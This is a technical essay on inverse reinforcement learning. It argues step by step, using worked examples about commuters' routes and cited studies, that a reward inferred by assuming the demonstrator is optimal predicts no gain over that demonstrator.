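# Why a reward inferred by assuming an optimal demonstrator cannot justify beating the demonstrator

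## Rewards, policies and learning a reward from demonstrations

Inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) is a family of methods for inferring what someone is trying to achieve from a record of their behaviour. Ordinary reinforcement learning starts with a reward, a numerical score for each situation or action, and searches for behaviour that collects as much of it as possible. IRL searches for a reward that would explain the recorded behaviour. Andrew Ng and Stuart Russell formulated the problem in 2000 in *Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning*. The person or program whose behaviour is recorded is the demonstrator, and almost anyone who makes decisions can be one. Kang (2026), in *A Lecture Note on Offline RL and IRL, Part II*, mentions workers choosing between job offers, physicians choosing treatments, customers redeeming coupons and expert pilots flying helicopters.

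A machine may be faster or more precise than the person who shows it a task, so copying that person perfectly can waste much of the machine's ability. People can also demonstrate a task badly even if they do it well. Brown, Goo and Niekum (2019) point out in *Better-than-Demonstrator Imitation Learning via Automatically-Ranked Demonstrations* that some people struggle to guide a robot by hand or steer it remotely, while others lack the precision or timing for the task itself.

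*Imitation Learning in the Deep Learning Era* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) stresses that an imitating agent is not in general meant to outperform its expert. It adds that an agent may match or even outperform the expert if it recovers the expert's reward and then applies standard reinforcement learning to it. However, *Inverse Reinforcement Learning without an Optimal Demonstrator* (Kim, Deshmukh and colleagues, 2026) observes that inverse reinforcement learning typically assumes the demonstrator's behaviour was already optimal, which is an odd assumption to make when the aim is to improve on that behaviour.

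### States, actions and returns

Nearly all of this work uses a Markov decision process, which models someone making a series of decisions. It consists of a set of states, a set of actions, the probability of each next state given the current state and action, a starting state (or a probability distribution over starting states), a discount factor $\gamma$ between 0 and 1, and a reward function $R$. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and action. For a car, the state might be its position, speed and surrounding traffic, and the actions might be steering and braking.

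A policy, $\pi$, is a rule giving the probability of each action in each state. Its return is the total reward that it collects in expectation, with later rewards counting for less:

$$J(\pi \mid R) = \mathbb{E}_\pi\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t R(s_t)\right]$$

With $\gamma = 0.9$, a reward ten steps away counts for about 35% of an immediate one, and a steady reward of 1 per step adds up to 10. A policy is optimal for $R$ if no available policy has a higher return under $R$.

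The true reward, $R^*$, measures success, and the learner never sees it. The inferred reward, $\hat R$, is the one the learner fits to the demonstrations. The learner has to infer a reward because people find rewards very hard to write down. *Apprenticeship Learning via Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Abbeel and Ng, 2004) gives the example of highway driving, where a driver trades off following distance, speed, distance from pedestrians, a mild preference for the middle lane and many other things. Abbeel and Ng wrote that they could both drive competently, but neither believed he could confidently specify the reward for driving well.

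To address this, they assumed that the true reward is a weighted sum of measurable features with unknown weights, $R^*(s) = w^* \cdot \phi(s)$. A policy's return then depends only on its feature counts $\Phi_\pi$, the expected discounted total of each feature under that policy, so $J(\pi \mid R) = w \cdot \Phi_\pi$.

Suppose a driver's policy averages 20 kilometres and 0.01 collisions per trip, and a rival policy takes a shorter, busier road and averages 16 kilometres and 0.03 collisions. If the true reward subtracts 1 point per kilometre and 500 per collision, the driver's return is −25 and the rival's is −31. If it subtracts only 100 per collision, the returns are −21 and −19, so the rival does better. The order flips at a collision penalty of 200, even though each policy's feature counts stay the same and only the reward weights change.

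The weighted sum can represent any reward that depends on the state and action if each state-action pair has its own feature. The feature counts are then how often the policy visits each pair, and together these counts are called the occupancy measure.

### Fitting a reward, then optimizing a policy

In practice, inverse reinforcement learning (IRL) has two steps. The learner fits a reward to the demonstrations, then runs reinforcement learning on that reward to get a policy.

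Fitting a reward requires a behavioural model, an assumed link between what the demonstrator wants and what the demonstrator does. *Generalizing Behavior via Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Closed-Form Reward Centroids* (Lazzati and Metelli, 2025) uses three popular models. The simplest makes the optimality assumption, that the demonstrator's policy is optimal for the demonstrator's reward. The other two let the demonstrator sometimes choose worse actions, with a probability that falls as the action gets worse. The optimality assumption combines two claims, that the demonstrator is trying to maximize the true reward and that the demonstrator succeeds. Abbeel and Ng assumed only that the demonstrator was trying, "without necessarily succeeding", and Brown and colleagues also allow for failure.

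Abbeel and Ng's algorithm starts from an arbitrary policy. It finds the weights under which the demonstrator beats every policy found so far by the widest margin, computes the optimal policy for those weights, adds it to the collection and repeats. Once the widest possible margin has shrunk to some small $\epsilon$, some mixture of the collected policies has feature counts within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's. Since the return is the weights times the feature counts, the mixture's return is also within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's under any weights of bounded size, including the true ones.

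This result gives the learner a guarantee about a reward that it may never recover. But the bound holds in both directions, so a policy within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator cannot be more than $\epsilon$ better.

### When nobody can add to the data

In many applications the demonstrations are a fixed log, a setting researchers call offline. Kang describes the log as a list of records, each holding a state, the action taken and the state that followed, with no reward. *BiCQL-ML* (2025), which proposes a method for this setting, gives the usual motive, which is that trying things out is often costly, risky or infeasible.

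A learner may be able to ask the demonstrator for more help. This matters most for behavioural cloning, which copies the demonstrator's actions by supervised learning and infers no reward. When a cloned policy makes a mistake, it can end up in a state the demonstrator never visited, where it is more likely to make another. *Inverse Reinforcement Learning Meets Large Language Model Post-Training* (2025), a survey, gives the standard bounds. For a policy with error rate $\epsilon$ over $T$ steps, the expected number of mistakes can grow like $T^2\epsilon$. If the learner can act and have the demonstrator correct it in the states it reaches, the number grows only like $T\epsilon$. At a 1% error rate over 100 steps, $T\epsilon$ is 1 and $T^2\epsilon$ is 100, which is a mistake at every step.

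The learner also loses the chance to practise. In the strict version of the setting, it does not know how the environment responds to actions and cannot find out, so it cannot explore behaviour missing from the log. According to the survey, this can hinder a policy from improving on the demonstrations. An inferred reward does not remove the problem. *Offline Inverse RL* describes rewards that are safe to optimize only when the logged behaviour covers the whole reachable part of the environment, and few demonstrators cover all of it.

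Methods differ in how much of the pipeline they run without an environment. *TROFI* (2025) works entirely offline. It learns a reward with the help of human preferences, labels every record in the log with that reward, and trains a policy on the labelled log. *Loop-Free Inverse Reinforcement Learning via Sequential Value Recovery with Q-Score Matching* (2026) also recovers its reward offline, but tests it on simulated mazes and a simulated kitchen by training a policy on the reward and running that policy in the original environment. This check is easy in a simulator but unavailable to a hospital that has only a file of past treatment decisions.

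### Why many rewards fit the same behaviour

Even an endless log would not determine the reward, because perfect information about optimal behaviour still leaves more than one reward possible. In *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, Cao, Cohen and Szpruch trace this point to Russell in 1998. Lazzati and Metelli extend it to all three of their behavioural models.

The extreme case is the reward that is zero everywhere. Every policy has a return of zero under it, so every policy is optimal. The zero reward is therefore always a possible answer to the IRL problem, as Jordan Alexander explains in The Gradient's *Learning from humans* (2018). Excluding it doesn't help much. Kim and colleagues do so by requiring rewards to be non-negative and to sum to 1 over all state-action pairs, but this still allows a uniform reward, under which every policy also has the same return.

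The rewards under which the demonstrator's policy is optimal form the feasible reward set. With weighted features, each rival policy $\pi$ contributes one condition on the weights, where $\Phi_D$ stands for the demonstrator's feature counts:

$$w \cdot (\Phi_D - \Phi_\pi) \ge 0$$

In the earlier example, the driver has 20 kilometres and 0.01 collisions, and the only rival has 16 and 0.03. The condition requires the charge per collision to be at least 200 times the charge per kilometre. Charges of 1 per kilometre and 500 per collision therefore fit, as do 1 and 5,000, or 2 and 1,000. A reward that gives the driver a point for every kilometre and ignores collisions also fits, because the driver covered the longer distance. Multiplying every weight by the same positive number, however small, never changes which policies are optimal, so the zero reward is at the tip of the feasible set whatever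 the demonstrator did.

On the same two roads, a learner that optimizes any of the non-zero rewards just listed will drive as the driver did. On a new road network, the reward for distance will send the learner on the longest trip it can find, while the others will not. Lazzati and Metelli's main concern is that rewards that explain the demonstrations equally well can have different optimal policies in another environment. Brown and colleagues prove a related result without changing the environment. In some decision problems, an inferred reward correctly ranks the expert's policy highest but scores two inferior policies as equal, although one is far worse under the true reward.

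IRL methods therefore need a rule for choosing within the feasible set. Ng and Russell preferred rewards that make the demonstrator's action better than the next best one by as wide a margin as possible and, among those, small and simple ones. Lazzati and Metelli average over a bounded part of the set. Such rules give the learner a single reward, but they reflect the designer's preferences and add no evidence about what the demonstrator wanted.

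### Two gains, and two ways to beat a demonstrator

Write $\pi_D$ for the demonstrator's policy and $\hat\pi$ for the learned one. The predicted gain is the return of the best policy minus the demonstrator's, both under the inferred reward:

$$\text{predicted gain} = \max_\pi J(\pi \mid \hat R) - J(\pi_D \mid \hat R)$$

Kim and colleagues call this quantity, for any given reward, the suboptimality gap. The actual gain is the return of the learned policy minus the demonstrator's, both under the true reward:

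$$\text{actual gain} = J(\hat\pi \mid R^*) - J(\pi_D \mid R^*)$$

The predicted gain can never be negative, because the demonstrator's own policy is among those available, but the actual gain can be. Suppose the learner infers a charge of 100 per collision when the true charge is 500. It switches to the short, busy road and predicts a gain of 2 points (−19 against −21), but it actually loses 6 (−31 against −25). A learner that assumed the driver was optimal would never have inferred 100, since the driver is not optimal under that charge. The next section uses this to prove that the optimality assumption forces the predicted gain to zero.

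A learner can compute the predicted gain from its inferred reward and a model of the environment, but computing the actual gain requires the true reward. Experiments on beating the demonstrator therefore mostly use games and simulators, where researchers know the true score and hide it from the learner.

Brown and colleagues define two senses of "better than the demonstrator". A policy extrapolates beyond the demonstrator if its expected true return exceeds the average true return of the recorded demonstrations, and beyond the best demonstration if it exceeds the highest. If five recorded attempts scored 2, 4, 4, 5 and 10, a policy with an expected return of 7 beats the average of 5 but not the best. Beating the average can be a modest achievement when the demonstrator is erratic, because a learner that knew which attempts were good could do it by copying only those. Beating the best attempt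 is harder, partly because luck may have raised the top score, and even a perfect copy of the demonstrator would usually fall short of it. With only a few recordings, even the average can differ noticeably from the long-run return of the demonstrator's policy, which is the baseline in the actual gain.

### A driver with three routes

A much smaller problem has all of these parts. A driver goes to work each morning by one of three routes. A log of 100 days shows route A on 60 days, route B on 30 and route C on 10. One day's choice doesn't affect the next, so the driver's policy is three probabilities, estimated from the log as 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1.

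Each route has some true value to the driver, $v_A$, $v_B$ and $v_C$, taking in travel time, tolls, stress and anything else that matters. Nobody wrote those down. The driver's average return per day is $0.6v_A + 0.3v_B + 0.1v_C$. A learner that took route A every day would earn $v_A$, for an actual gain of

$$0.4v_A - 0.3v_B - 0.1v_C$$

That is positive if A is the best route, and well below zero if A, which the driver took on 60 of the 100 days, is the worst. The log records 100 choices but no values, so we can't determine the sign from it without assuming something about how this driver chooses.

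## The circular argument, premise by premise

*Algorithms for inverse reinforcement learning* describes its task as extracting a reward function "given observed, optimal behavior". A reward therefore counts as a solution only if the demonstrator is optimal under it. This requirement is reasonable for explaining or copying the behaviour, but it is a bad starting point for improving on it, because the demonstrator already gets the highest possible return under every such reward.

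### What optimal behaviour implies about the reward

Ng and Russell turned the optimality assumption into a set of inequalities. Oh, in *Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, a robot-learning lecture at Seoul National University, sets out the steps for a reward that depends only on the state. Relabel the actions so that the demonstrator takes action $a_1$ in every state, and let $V(s)$ be the return that the demonstrator's policy collects from state $s$ onwards. The policy is optimal if, in every state, $a_1$ gives the largest value of

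$$R(s) + \gamma \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s')$$

The reward $R(s)$ is the same whichever action the demonstrator takes, and $\gamma$ is a fixed positive number, so neither affects which action comes out on top. What remains is a comparison of next states:

$$\sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a_1)\, V(s') \;\ge\; \sum_{s'} P(s' \mid s, a)\, V(s') \quad \text{for every state } s \text{ and action } a$$

The demonstrator's action has to lead to states that are, on average, at least as good as those any other action leads to. $V$ is a linear function of the reward, so each inequality is a linear condition on the reward, like the condition for the two roads in the previous section.

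These inequalities compare the demonstrator's policy only with single changes of action. They are enough to show that the policy is optimal, because if no single change improves a policy in any state, no combination of changes does either. With 20 states and 5 actions, the learner checks 80 inequalities instead of comparing about 95 trillion deterministic policies.

A worker decides each day whether to spend the next day at the office or at home, and always picks the office. The reward is $y$ for a day at the office and $x$ for a day at home, with $\gamma = 0.9$. The worker's return is $10y$ starting at the office and $x + 9y$ starting at home. The inequality is then $10y \ge x + 9y$, which simplifies to $y \ge x$. Rewards of 3 for the office and 1 for home satisfy it, as do rewards of 1 for each, but rewards of 1 for the office and 3 for home do not.

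Now suppose the worker goes in out of habit but would be better off at home, with a true reward of 1 for the office and 3 for home. Starting from the office, going in every day earns 10, and staying home from the next day on earns 28. The worker could gain 18, but the learner has ruled out the true reward because it fails the inequality. If the learner instead settles on 3 for the office and 1 for home, it calculates that staying home would earn 12, compared with 30 for going in every day.

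### The argument

With the terms from the previous section, the argument runs as follows.

1. The learner assumes that no available policy earns more true reward than the demonstrator's.
2. It therefore keeps a reward $R$ only if $J(\pi_D \mid R) \ge J(\pi \mid R)$ for every available policy $\pi$.
3. It chooses the inferred reward $\hat R$ from the rewards it kept.
4. No policy has a higher return than the demonstrator's under $\hat R$, so the predicted gain is at most zero. The demonstrator's own policy is available, so the predicted gain is also at least zero. It is exactly zero.
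5. The learner has no other information about the true reward.
6. The learner therefore has no reason to expect any policy to beat the demonstrator.

Steps 1 to 4 are a short proof. The argument is circular because the learner assumes that nobody can beat the demonstrator, then evaluates behavior with a reward it chose to fit that assumption. Optimizing that reward therefore can't test the assumption.

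The proof doesn't depend on the number of recordings or the rule for choosing within the feasible set. Under the all-zero reward, every policy ties with the demonstrator. If a reward with a wide margin exists, Ng and Russell's preference for one makes every departure from the demonstrator's actions a loss. In both cases, the largest predicted gain over the demonstrator is zero. Identifying the right feasible reward is hard, but doing so wouldn't create any room for improvement.

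The optimality assumption rules out the common hope that the learner will recover the demonstrator's real reward and then outperform the demonstrator by optimizing it, when both act in the same environment with the same actions available. The true reward passes the test in step 2 only if the demonstrator is optimal for it, in which case the learner cannot do better. If the demonstrator is not optimal, the learner has already rejected the true reward.

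The assumption also makes bad behaviour look deliberate. The driver from the earlier example averages 20 kilometres and 0.01 collisions per trip. If a rival policy covers the same distance with no collisions, the driver can only be optimal if collisions have zero or positive reward. More recordings of the same driver won't change this, because the learner treats each collision as one a perfect driver chose to accept. If the learner rules out positive rewards for collisions, it may find that no reward fits, which the next section discusses.

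Brown, Goo and colleagues (2019), in *Extrapolating Beyond Suboptimal Demonstrations via Inverse Reinforcement Learning from Observations*, call the general problem a critical flaw of existing IRL methods. They write that these methods typically look for a reward that makes the demonstrations near-optimal, so a suboptimal demonstrator leads to a suboptimal learner. Near-optimality is slightly weaker than the optimality in step 2. If the learner keeps rewards under which the demonstrator falls short of optimal by at most $\epsilon$, the same reasoning caps the predicted gain at $\epsilon$ instead of zero.

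### A learner that is unsure of the reward

A learner may not want to commit to one reward. It can instead hold a probability distribution over rewards and choose the policy with the highest expected return. This helps when several rewards fit, but it doesn't get around the argument. Write $p(R)$ for the probability of reward $R$ after seeing the demonstrations. The expected gain of a policy $\pi$ is

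$$\sum_R p(R)\,\big[\,J(\pi \mid R) - J(\pi_D \mid R)\,\big]$$

If the demonstrator is optimal under every reward with positive probability, every bracket is zero or negative. The sum is then also zero or negative, so no policy has a positive expected gain.

In the two-road example, suppose the learner is sure that the reward deducts 1 point per kilometre but is unsure of the collision penalty. It gives probability 0.5 to a penalty of 300 points, 0.3 to 500 and 0.2 to 1,000. The demonstrator is optimal under all three, since the short, busy road is better only when the penalty is below 200. Switching to that road would change the return by −2, −6 or −16 points, which averages to −6. Returns are linear in the reward, so −6 is also the change at the average penalty, 500. For the same reason, if the demonstrator is optimal under each of several rewards, it is also optimal under their average.

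To expect a gain, the learner has to give some probability to rewards under which the demonstrator makes mistakes, and a small probability won't be enough. If it moves a tenth of its probability to a charge of 100, at which the busy road is better by 2 points, the expected change from switching is still −5.2. Switching looks worthwhile only if the probability of a 100-point charge is above 75%. Bayesian IRL methods usually use a noisy behavioural model, which gives such rewards some probability. A later section examines what that model assumes.

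### The driver with three routes, assumed optimal

The driver who took route A on 60 days, B on 30 and C on 10 shows how much the optimality assumption can erase. Let $m$ be the value of the best route. If the driver's mix is optimal, its average value must equal $m$, so

$$0.6\,(m - v_A) + 0.3\,(m - v_B) + 0.1\,(m - v_C) = 0$$

None of these terms can be negative, so all three must be zero, and $v_A = v_B = v_C = m$. The routes are equally good, so every policy ties with the driver's, and the actual gain from always taking route A, $0.4v_A - 0.3v_B - 0.1v_C$, is zero.

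The inferred reward doesn't depend on how often the driver took each route. A split of 98, 1 and 1 would have given the same answer as 60, 30 and 10. If the driver had taken route A on all 100 days, the learner could infer only that A was at least as good as the others. If the driver had taken route C on just one of those days, perhaps after missing a turn, the learner would have to conclude that A and C were equally good.

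Kim and colleagues explain this geometrically. Each policy is a point whose coordinates are how often it takes each action in each state. A reward corresponds to a direction, and the optimal policies are the points farthest along it. The driver's possible policies form a triangle whose corners are "always A", "always B" and "always C". The 60/30/10 mix is inside the triangle, so it is never the farthest point in any direction. It is optimal only if the reward gives every route the same value.

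The same thing happens in longer decision problems. If a demonstrator assumed to be optimal sometimes takes every available action in every state, the actions in each state must be equally good, and every policy scores the same under the inferred reward. Human recordings are rarely that varied, but the more they vary, the flatter the reward inferred by assuming exact optimality.

### Beating the demonstrator without a reason to expect it

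The learner may still beat the demonstrator. The proof is about the return under the inferred reward, but the actual gain depends on the true reward.

If the demonstrator's policy is the only optimal one under the inferred reward, a learner that optimizes perfectly will reproduce it, so its actual gain over the demonstrator will be zero. If other policies tie with it, the actual gain depends on how the learner breaks the tie. Suppose routes A, B and C are truly worth 10, 6 and 2, and the driver averages 8. A learner that settles on A gains 2, one that settles on B loses 2 and one that settles on C loses 6, although the inferred reward is the same in all three cases. Choosing a route at random would earn 6 on average, 2 less than the driver. If the values of A and C were swapped, the driver would average 4, and choosing at random would gain 2 on average.

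A learner could break the tie by picking the route that the driver took most often. This works whenever that route is better than the driver's average, but it assumes that people choose good options more often than bad ones, which contradicts the assumption that this driver is already perfect. Cleaning the log by keeping only the most common action in each state makes the same assumption. The cleaned log contains only A, so the learner concludes that A is at least as good as B and C, and the real driver, who sometimes took B and C, can now be suboptimal. The predicted gain over the real driver comes from the decision to treat 40 mornings as mistakes.

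A learner can also beat the demonstrator by accident. If it doesn't fully optimize its inferred reward, it will drift away from the demonstrator's behavior, and some of those changes may be improvements. A later section looks at an imitation method that outperformed its demonstrator on Hopper, a simulated one-legged robot. Given such results, Brown and colleagues' claim that existing IRL methods are unable to significantly outperform the demonstrator is best read as a description of how those methods tend to perform. The claim doesn't follow from the proof, which shows only that the inferred reward gives no reason to expect the learner to do better than the demonstrator.

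If a method beat its demonstrators in 50 games out of 50, it would be sensible to expect the same in a 51st similar game, whatever its inferred rewards predicted. The evidence would be the true scores from the first 50 games. For a task without a known score, we would have to assume that the method's success carries over from tasks that have one.

### A route the driver could not take

The proof compares the demonstrator with "every available policy", but the learner may have policies available that the demonstrator didn't. The environment may also have changed since the demonstrations. An optimal demonstrator did as well as possible with the options it had, but we can't directly infer from its optimality how good new options are.

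Suppose a fourth route, D, runs through a tunnel too narrow for the driver's van but wide enough for the learner's smaller car. Routes A, B and C each take 20 minutes, and D takes 12. If the driver was optimal, A, B and C are equally good, but D can have any value, since the driver could not have taken it.

To put a value on D, the learner has to describe the routes by a shared feature, such as travel time. If the reward subtracts 1 point per minute, A, B and C are worth −20 and D is worth −12, so the predicted gain from switching to D is 8 points. But the driver might prefer a trip of about 20 minutes, perhaps to finish an audio lesson. The reward might then subtract 1 point for each minute above or below 20. In that case A, B and C are worth 0 and D is worth −8, so the learner should avoid D. Both rewards fit the 100 recorded mornings perfectly. More mornings on the same routes wouldn't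 show which is right, because every recorded trip took 20 minutes.

Most commuters prefer shorter trips, so a designer who assumes this is probably right. But then the evidence for a gain is general knowledge about commuters and the fact that D is shorter, and almost none of it comes from the log.

In other cases the log does contribute, and the optimality assumption can then help justify a claim to beat the demonstrator. For example, a second driver has three routes. Route A takes 20 minutes and is free, B takes 16 minutes with a toll of 1, and C takes 15 minutes with a toll of 3. The driver always takes B. The assumed reward subtracts the toll and a fixed amount $c$ for each minute. If B is optimal, the 4 minutes it saves over A are worth at least the toll of 1, so $c \ge 0.25$. The 1 minute that C would save is worth at most the extra toll of 2, so $c \le 2$. Now a tunnel opens that takes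 10 minutes and has a toll of 2. It saves 6 minutes over B for an extra toll of 1, a gain of $6c - 1$. This is between 0.5 and 11, so the tunnel is better than B under every reward that fits the driver's choices.

This is an exception to the argument. The driver's choices narrowed down the value of a minute enough to favour a route the driver had never seen. To reach that conclusion, the learner had to assume both that the driver was optimal and that every minute saved is worth the same. The same choices would also make sense if the driver only had to arrive within 16 minutes and the penalty for being late were greater than the toll of 1. Saving 6 more minutes would then be worth nothing, and the tunnel would lose 1 point because of its higher toll. The log contains no trip shorter than 15 minutes, so it can't show whether the driver values those further savings.

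The learner can also outperform the demonstrator in a changed environment if the demonstrator copes badly with the change. Someone may play a game perfectly with an hour to think but badly with a minute. A reward inferred from the slow games, where the optimality assumption is plausible, could guide a program that beats the same person in the fast ones. Justifying the claim that the program does better then depends on the person wanting the same thing in both, and on the slow games having shown enough of what that is. This is consistent with the proof because the learner never assumed that the person was optimal in the fast games.

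The learner may also be less able than the demonstrator. *Going Beyond Expert Performance via Deep Implicit Imitation Reinforcement Learning* (Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis, 2025) gives the example of a surgeon, whose movements are finer and more varied than a surgical robot's. The learner may then be unable to carry out the demonstrator's policy, and its best performance under the inferred reward may be worse than the demonstration.

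### Watching the demonstrator in many environments

The learner could rely less on assumed features by watching the same demonstrator elsewhere. If the first driver moved to a town with routes of 12, 20 and 28 minutes, the learner could soon tell from the driver's choices there whether shorter trips were better.

Cao and colleagues studied when this works in theory. They assumed an entropy-regularized demonstrator, who maximizes reward plus a bonus for acting more randomly. Such a demonstrator takes better actions more often but still takes the others, so the 60/30/10 log would no longer imply that the routes tie. Demonstrations of the same reward in sufficiently different environments, or under two different discount factors, then determine the reward up to a constant.

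In *Inferring Transferable Rewards via Active Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Villin, Freihaut and colleagues (2026) let the learner choose the environments in which it watches the expert. Their algorithm first cycles through a fixed set of environments, requesting demonstrations in each, then repeatedly picks the one that should reveal most about the parts of the reward that are still uncertain. They prove that the learner's worst shortfall across the set, compared with an optimal policy for the expert's reward, shrinks roughly in proportion to one over the number of demonstrations.

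One experiment used sets of 10 random environments, each with 20 states and 5 actions, and gave the learner 100 demonstrations. It then measured the worst shortfall across 1,000 environments that the learner had not seen. In the sets with the most uneven differences between environments, the worst shortfall was 0.126 for a version that chose actively from the start, 0.244 for learners that inferred a reward from one environment, and 0.200 for behavioural cloning from one environment. So a reward fitted in a single environment carried over worse than copying the actions, as the two readings of route D would suggest.

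They also found that the learner often asked to watch the expert in mazes where every goal was out of reach. These mazes are still informative because the expert moves at random in them, which shows that all the reachable squares are equally good.

The simulated experts in these experiments were optimal, in the entropy-regularized sense, so there was no room to beat them on that measure. An appendix considers experts who are not. It covers an expert who is slightly mistaken about the objective, or who acts more or less randomly than the learner supposes, and it represents both as an expert who is optimal for a reward close to the true one. The learner's worst shortfall then has two parts:

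$$\text{shortfall} \;\lesssim\; \text{estimation error} + \varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$$

Here $\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$ is the expert's worst shortfall under the true reward. The estimation error shrinks with more demonstrations, but, as Villin and colleagues write, "No amount of demonstrations removes this bias." In their summary, the learned reward transfers as well as the expert does.

With unlimited demonstrations, the learner recovers everything the environments can reveal about the reward the expert followed. Optimizing that reward in any of those environments reproduces the expert's policy there, mistakes included, so the learner does no better than the expert. For example, a delivery driver might believe the job is to minimize distance when the employer cares about time. Watching this driver in twenty towns would make the learner very confident that the goal is to minimize distance.

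The formula is only an upper bound, so it doesn't rule out a learner that does better than the expert. It also omits a constant factor on $\varepsilon_{\text{mis}}$, which works out to about 16 in the proof, so the guarantee alone would allow a learner much worse than the expert. The result applies only to small errors and to demonstrators who vary their actions in the way entropy regularization describes, which excludes a demonstrator who never varies.

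For a new environment, the bound gains another term for aspects of the reward that none of the training environments reveal. For example, the driver's recorded trips all took 20 minutes, so they don't show how much travel time matters to him. More demonstrations in the same towns don't shrink this term either, though adding a town with routes of different lengths would. No choice of towns would fix the error that comes from the delivery driver being mistaken about the job.

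### Learners that observe the true reward

Step 5 is the assumption that the learner has no other information about the true reward. Some methods beat their demonstrators by using such information. For example, a learner that drove routes A, B and C for a few weeks and received a score for each trip could work out whether route A was better than the driver's mix of routes, without assuming anything about how the driver chose.

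Chrysomallis and Chalkiadakis built a learner of this type. It learns from recordings that contain states but no actions, and it infers each missing action from the most similar step in its own experience. It also plays the game, with the real score as its reward. At each training update, it weighs learning from the expert's step against learning from its own. The weight on the expert depends on how much better the expert's action looks under the learner's current estimates of future reward, and on how reliable those estimates and the inferred actions are.

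They tested it on MinAtar, a set of small games modelled on Atari. The experts were programs trained with ordinary reinforcement learning and deliberately stopped early to leave room for improvement. On Space Invaders the experts scored 95, while the learner reached 115 with 15,000 recorded steps, 170 with 30,000 and 186 with 100,000. On Space Invaders and two other games, they also ran imitation methods that learned from the recordings without using the game's score. Two of these methods came close to the expert, but none passed it.

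This fits the argument but isn't a clean test of it, because the methods differ in more than their access to the score, and none is a standard IRL method with an explicit optimality assumption. The weight on the expert is better evidence. In Space Invaders it rose early in training, levelled off, and fell almost to zero by the end, as the learner's own experience became the better guide. The recordings mainly sped up learning. In four of the five games, the learner's returns were 24% to 130% higher than those of a standard reinforcement learning program with the same amount of practice and no expert. In the fifth, Freeway, the two did about equally well.

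They also tried learners whose actions differed from the expert's. In one maze, where a ball had to roll to a goal, the expert could push the ball only up, down, left or right. The learner could push it only diagonally, so it could never repeat an expert's step. An extended version of the method looked for short sequences of the learner's own moves that rejoined the expert's path. It reached a score of 0.95 after about 211,000 steps, while standard reinforcement learning reached 0.83 after about 300,000. Both received the maze's own reward, which subtracted a little for each step and added a large bonus at the goal.

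## Why a fitted reward sometimes predicts a gain anyway

People who fit a reward under the optimality assumption often find a policy that outscores the demonstrator on that same reward. By the proof in the previous section, this can only happen if the demonstrator isn't optimal under the fitted reward, so the fit has failed. This usually happens either because no reward the learner could choose makes the demonstrator optimal, or because the learner never compared the demonstrator's action with the one that now looks better. The first can be a good reason to expect an improvement, but the second almost never is.

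### No available reward fits

A learner that can choose any reward will always find one under which the demonstrator is optimal, because every policy is optimal under the all-zero reward. Designers usually exclude that reward, for example by fixing a list of features and requiring their weights to add up to 1. The demonstrator may not be optimal under any of the remaining rewards. A learner that minimizes violations of optimality will then return the reward that comes closest.

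Suppose there are two features, both desirable, with non-negative weights $w_1$ and $w_2$ that sum to 1. The demonstrator's feature counts are (0.5, 0.5), and another available policy has (0.7, 0.6). The other policy's advantage is

$$0.2\,w_1 + 0.1\,w_2 = 0.1 + 0.1\,w_1$$

The predicted gain over the demonstrator is at least 0.1 whatever the weights are, so no allowed reward makes the demonstrator optimal. The closest one puts all the weight on the second feature and predicts a gain of 0.1.

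If the true reward is one of the allowed ones, the actual gain is also at least 0.1. The learner has a good reason to switch but no longer any reason to call the demonstrator optimal, because the data are inconsistent with that. The gain follows from the designer's claim that both features are desirable and from the fact that another policy collects more of each. The demonstrations supply only the baseline of (0.5, 0.5).

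A policy that is better on one feature and equal on the others isn't guaranteed a higher reward. The driver from the earlier example has 0.01 collisions per trip, and a rival covers the same distance with none. If the designer specifies only that collisions can't earn points, a reward that ignores collisions still makes the driver optimal. If the designer specifies that each collision loses at least 100 points, no allowed reward makes the driver optimal, and the rival scores at least 1 point more per trip. The signs of the weights alone don't determine whether the driver beats the other rival, which is better than the driver on one feature and worse on the other.

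### Matching the demonstrator throws the gain away

We can run Abbeel and Ng's feature-matching algorithm on the example by adding a third policy at (0.3, 0.4) and starting there. The demonstrator is ahead of this policy by 0.2 on the first feature and 0.1 on the second, so the weights that favour the demonstrator most are in the ratio 2 to 1. The best policy for those weights is the one at (0.7, 0.6), which beats the demonstrator, and the algorithm adds it to the collection.

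In the next round, the demonstrator is exactly halfway between the two policies in the collection, so no weights put the demonstrator ahead of both. The algorithm stops and, on each run, picks one of the two policies with equal probability. One is better than the demonstrator and the other is worse, and on average the algorithm gets (0.5, 0.5).

The two-sided guarantee from the first section applies here. Matching keeps the return within $\epsilon$ of the demonstrator's, which rules out a large gain as well as a large loss. The guarantee doesn't require an optimal demonstrator, since a policy that matches a poor one will do about as poorly.

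The algorithm did find the better policy along the way. Abbeel and Ng suggest that the designer could inspect the collected policies and choose one that performs acceptably, and show that with $k$ features they need to examine at most $k + 1$. In the example, a designer who looked at both would choose (0.7, 0.6), but that gain would come from the designer's judgement. The reward from the first round also predicted a gain, but the algorithm had fitted it by comparing the demonstrator with just one poor policy.

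### Planning for the worst weights

Syed and Schapire (2007), in *A Game-Theoretic Approach to Apprenticeship Learning*, replaced matching with a game. The learner chooses a policy, which may be a random mixture of several, and an opponent then chooses the weights that make this policy look worst compared with the demonstrator. The weights have to be non-negative and sum to 1, so the designer must already know which direction of each feature is good. The value of the game is

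$$v^* = \max_{\pi}\, \min_{w}\; w \cdot (\Phi_\pi - \Phi_D)$$

A theorem by von Neumann allows the two players to move in the other order without changing the value:

$$v^* = \min_{w}\, \Big[\max_{\pi}\; w \cdot \Phi_\pi - w \cdot \Phi_D\Big]$$

The bracket is the predicted gain under the weights $w$. It can't be negative, so $v^*$ can't be either. The value $v^*$ is zero if some allowed reward makes the demonstrator optimal and positive if none does. Within a fixed class of rewards, a guaranteed gain therefore requires the optimality assumption to be false.

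Suppose the example also includes a policy at (0.4, 0.9). By itself it doesn't guarantee a gain, because it is worse than the demonstrator on the first feature. But a mixture that uses (0.7, 0.6) five times out of six and (0.4, 0.9) the rest of the time has feature counts of (0.65, 0.65). It beats the demonstrator by 0.15 under every allowed set of weights, compared with a guaranteed gain of 0.1 for (0.7, 0.6) alone.

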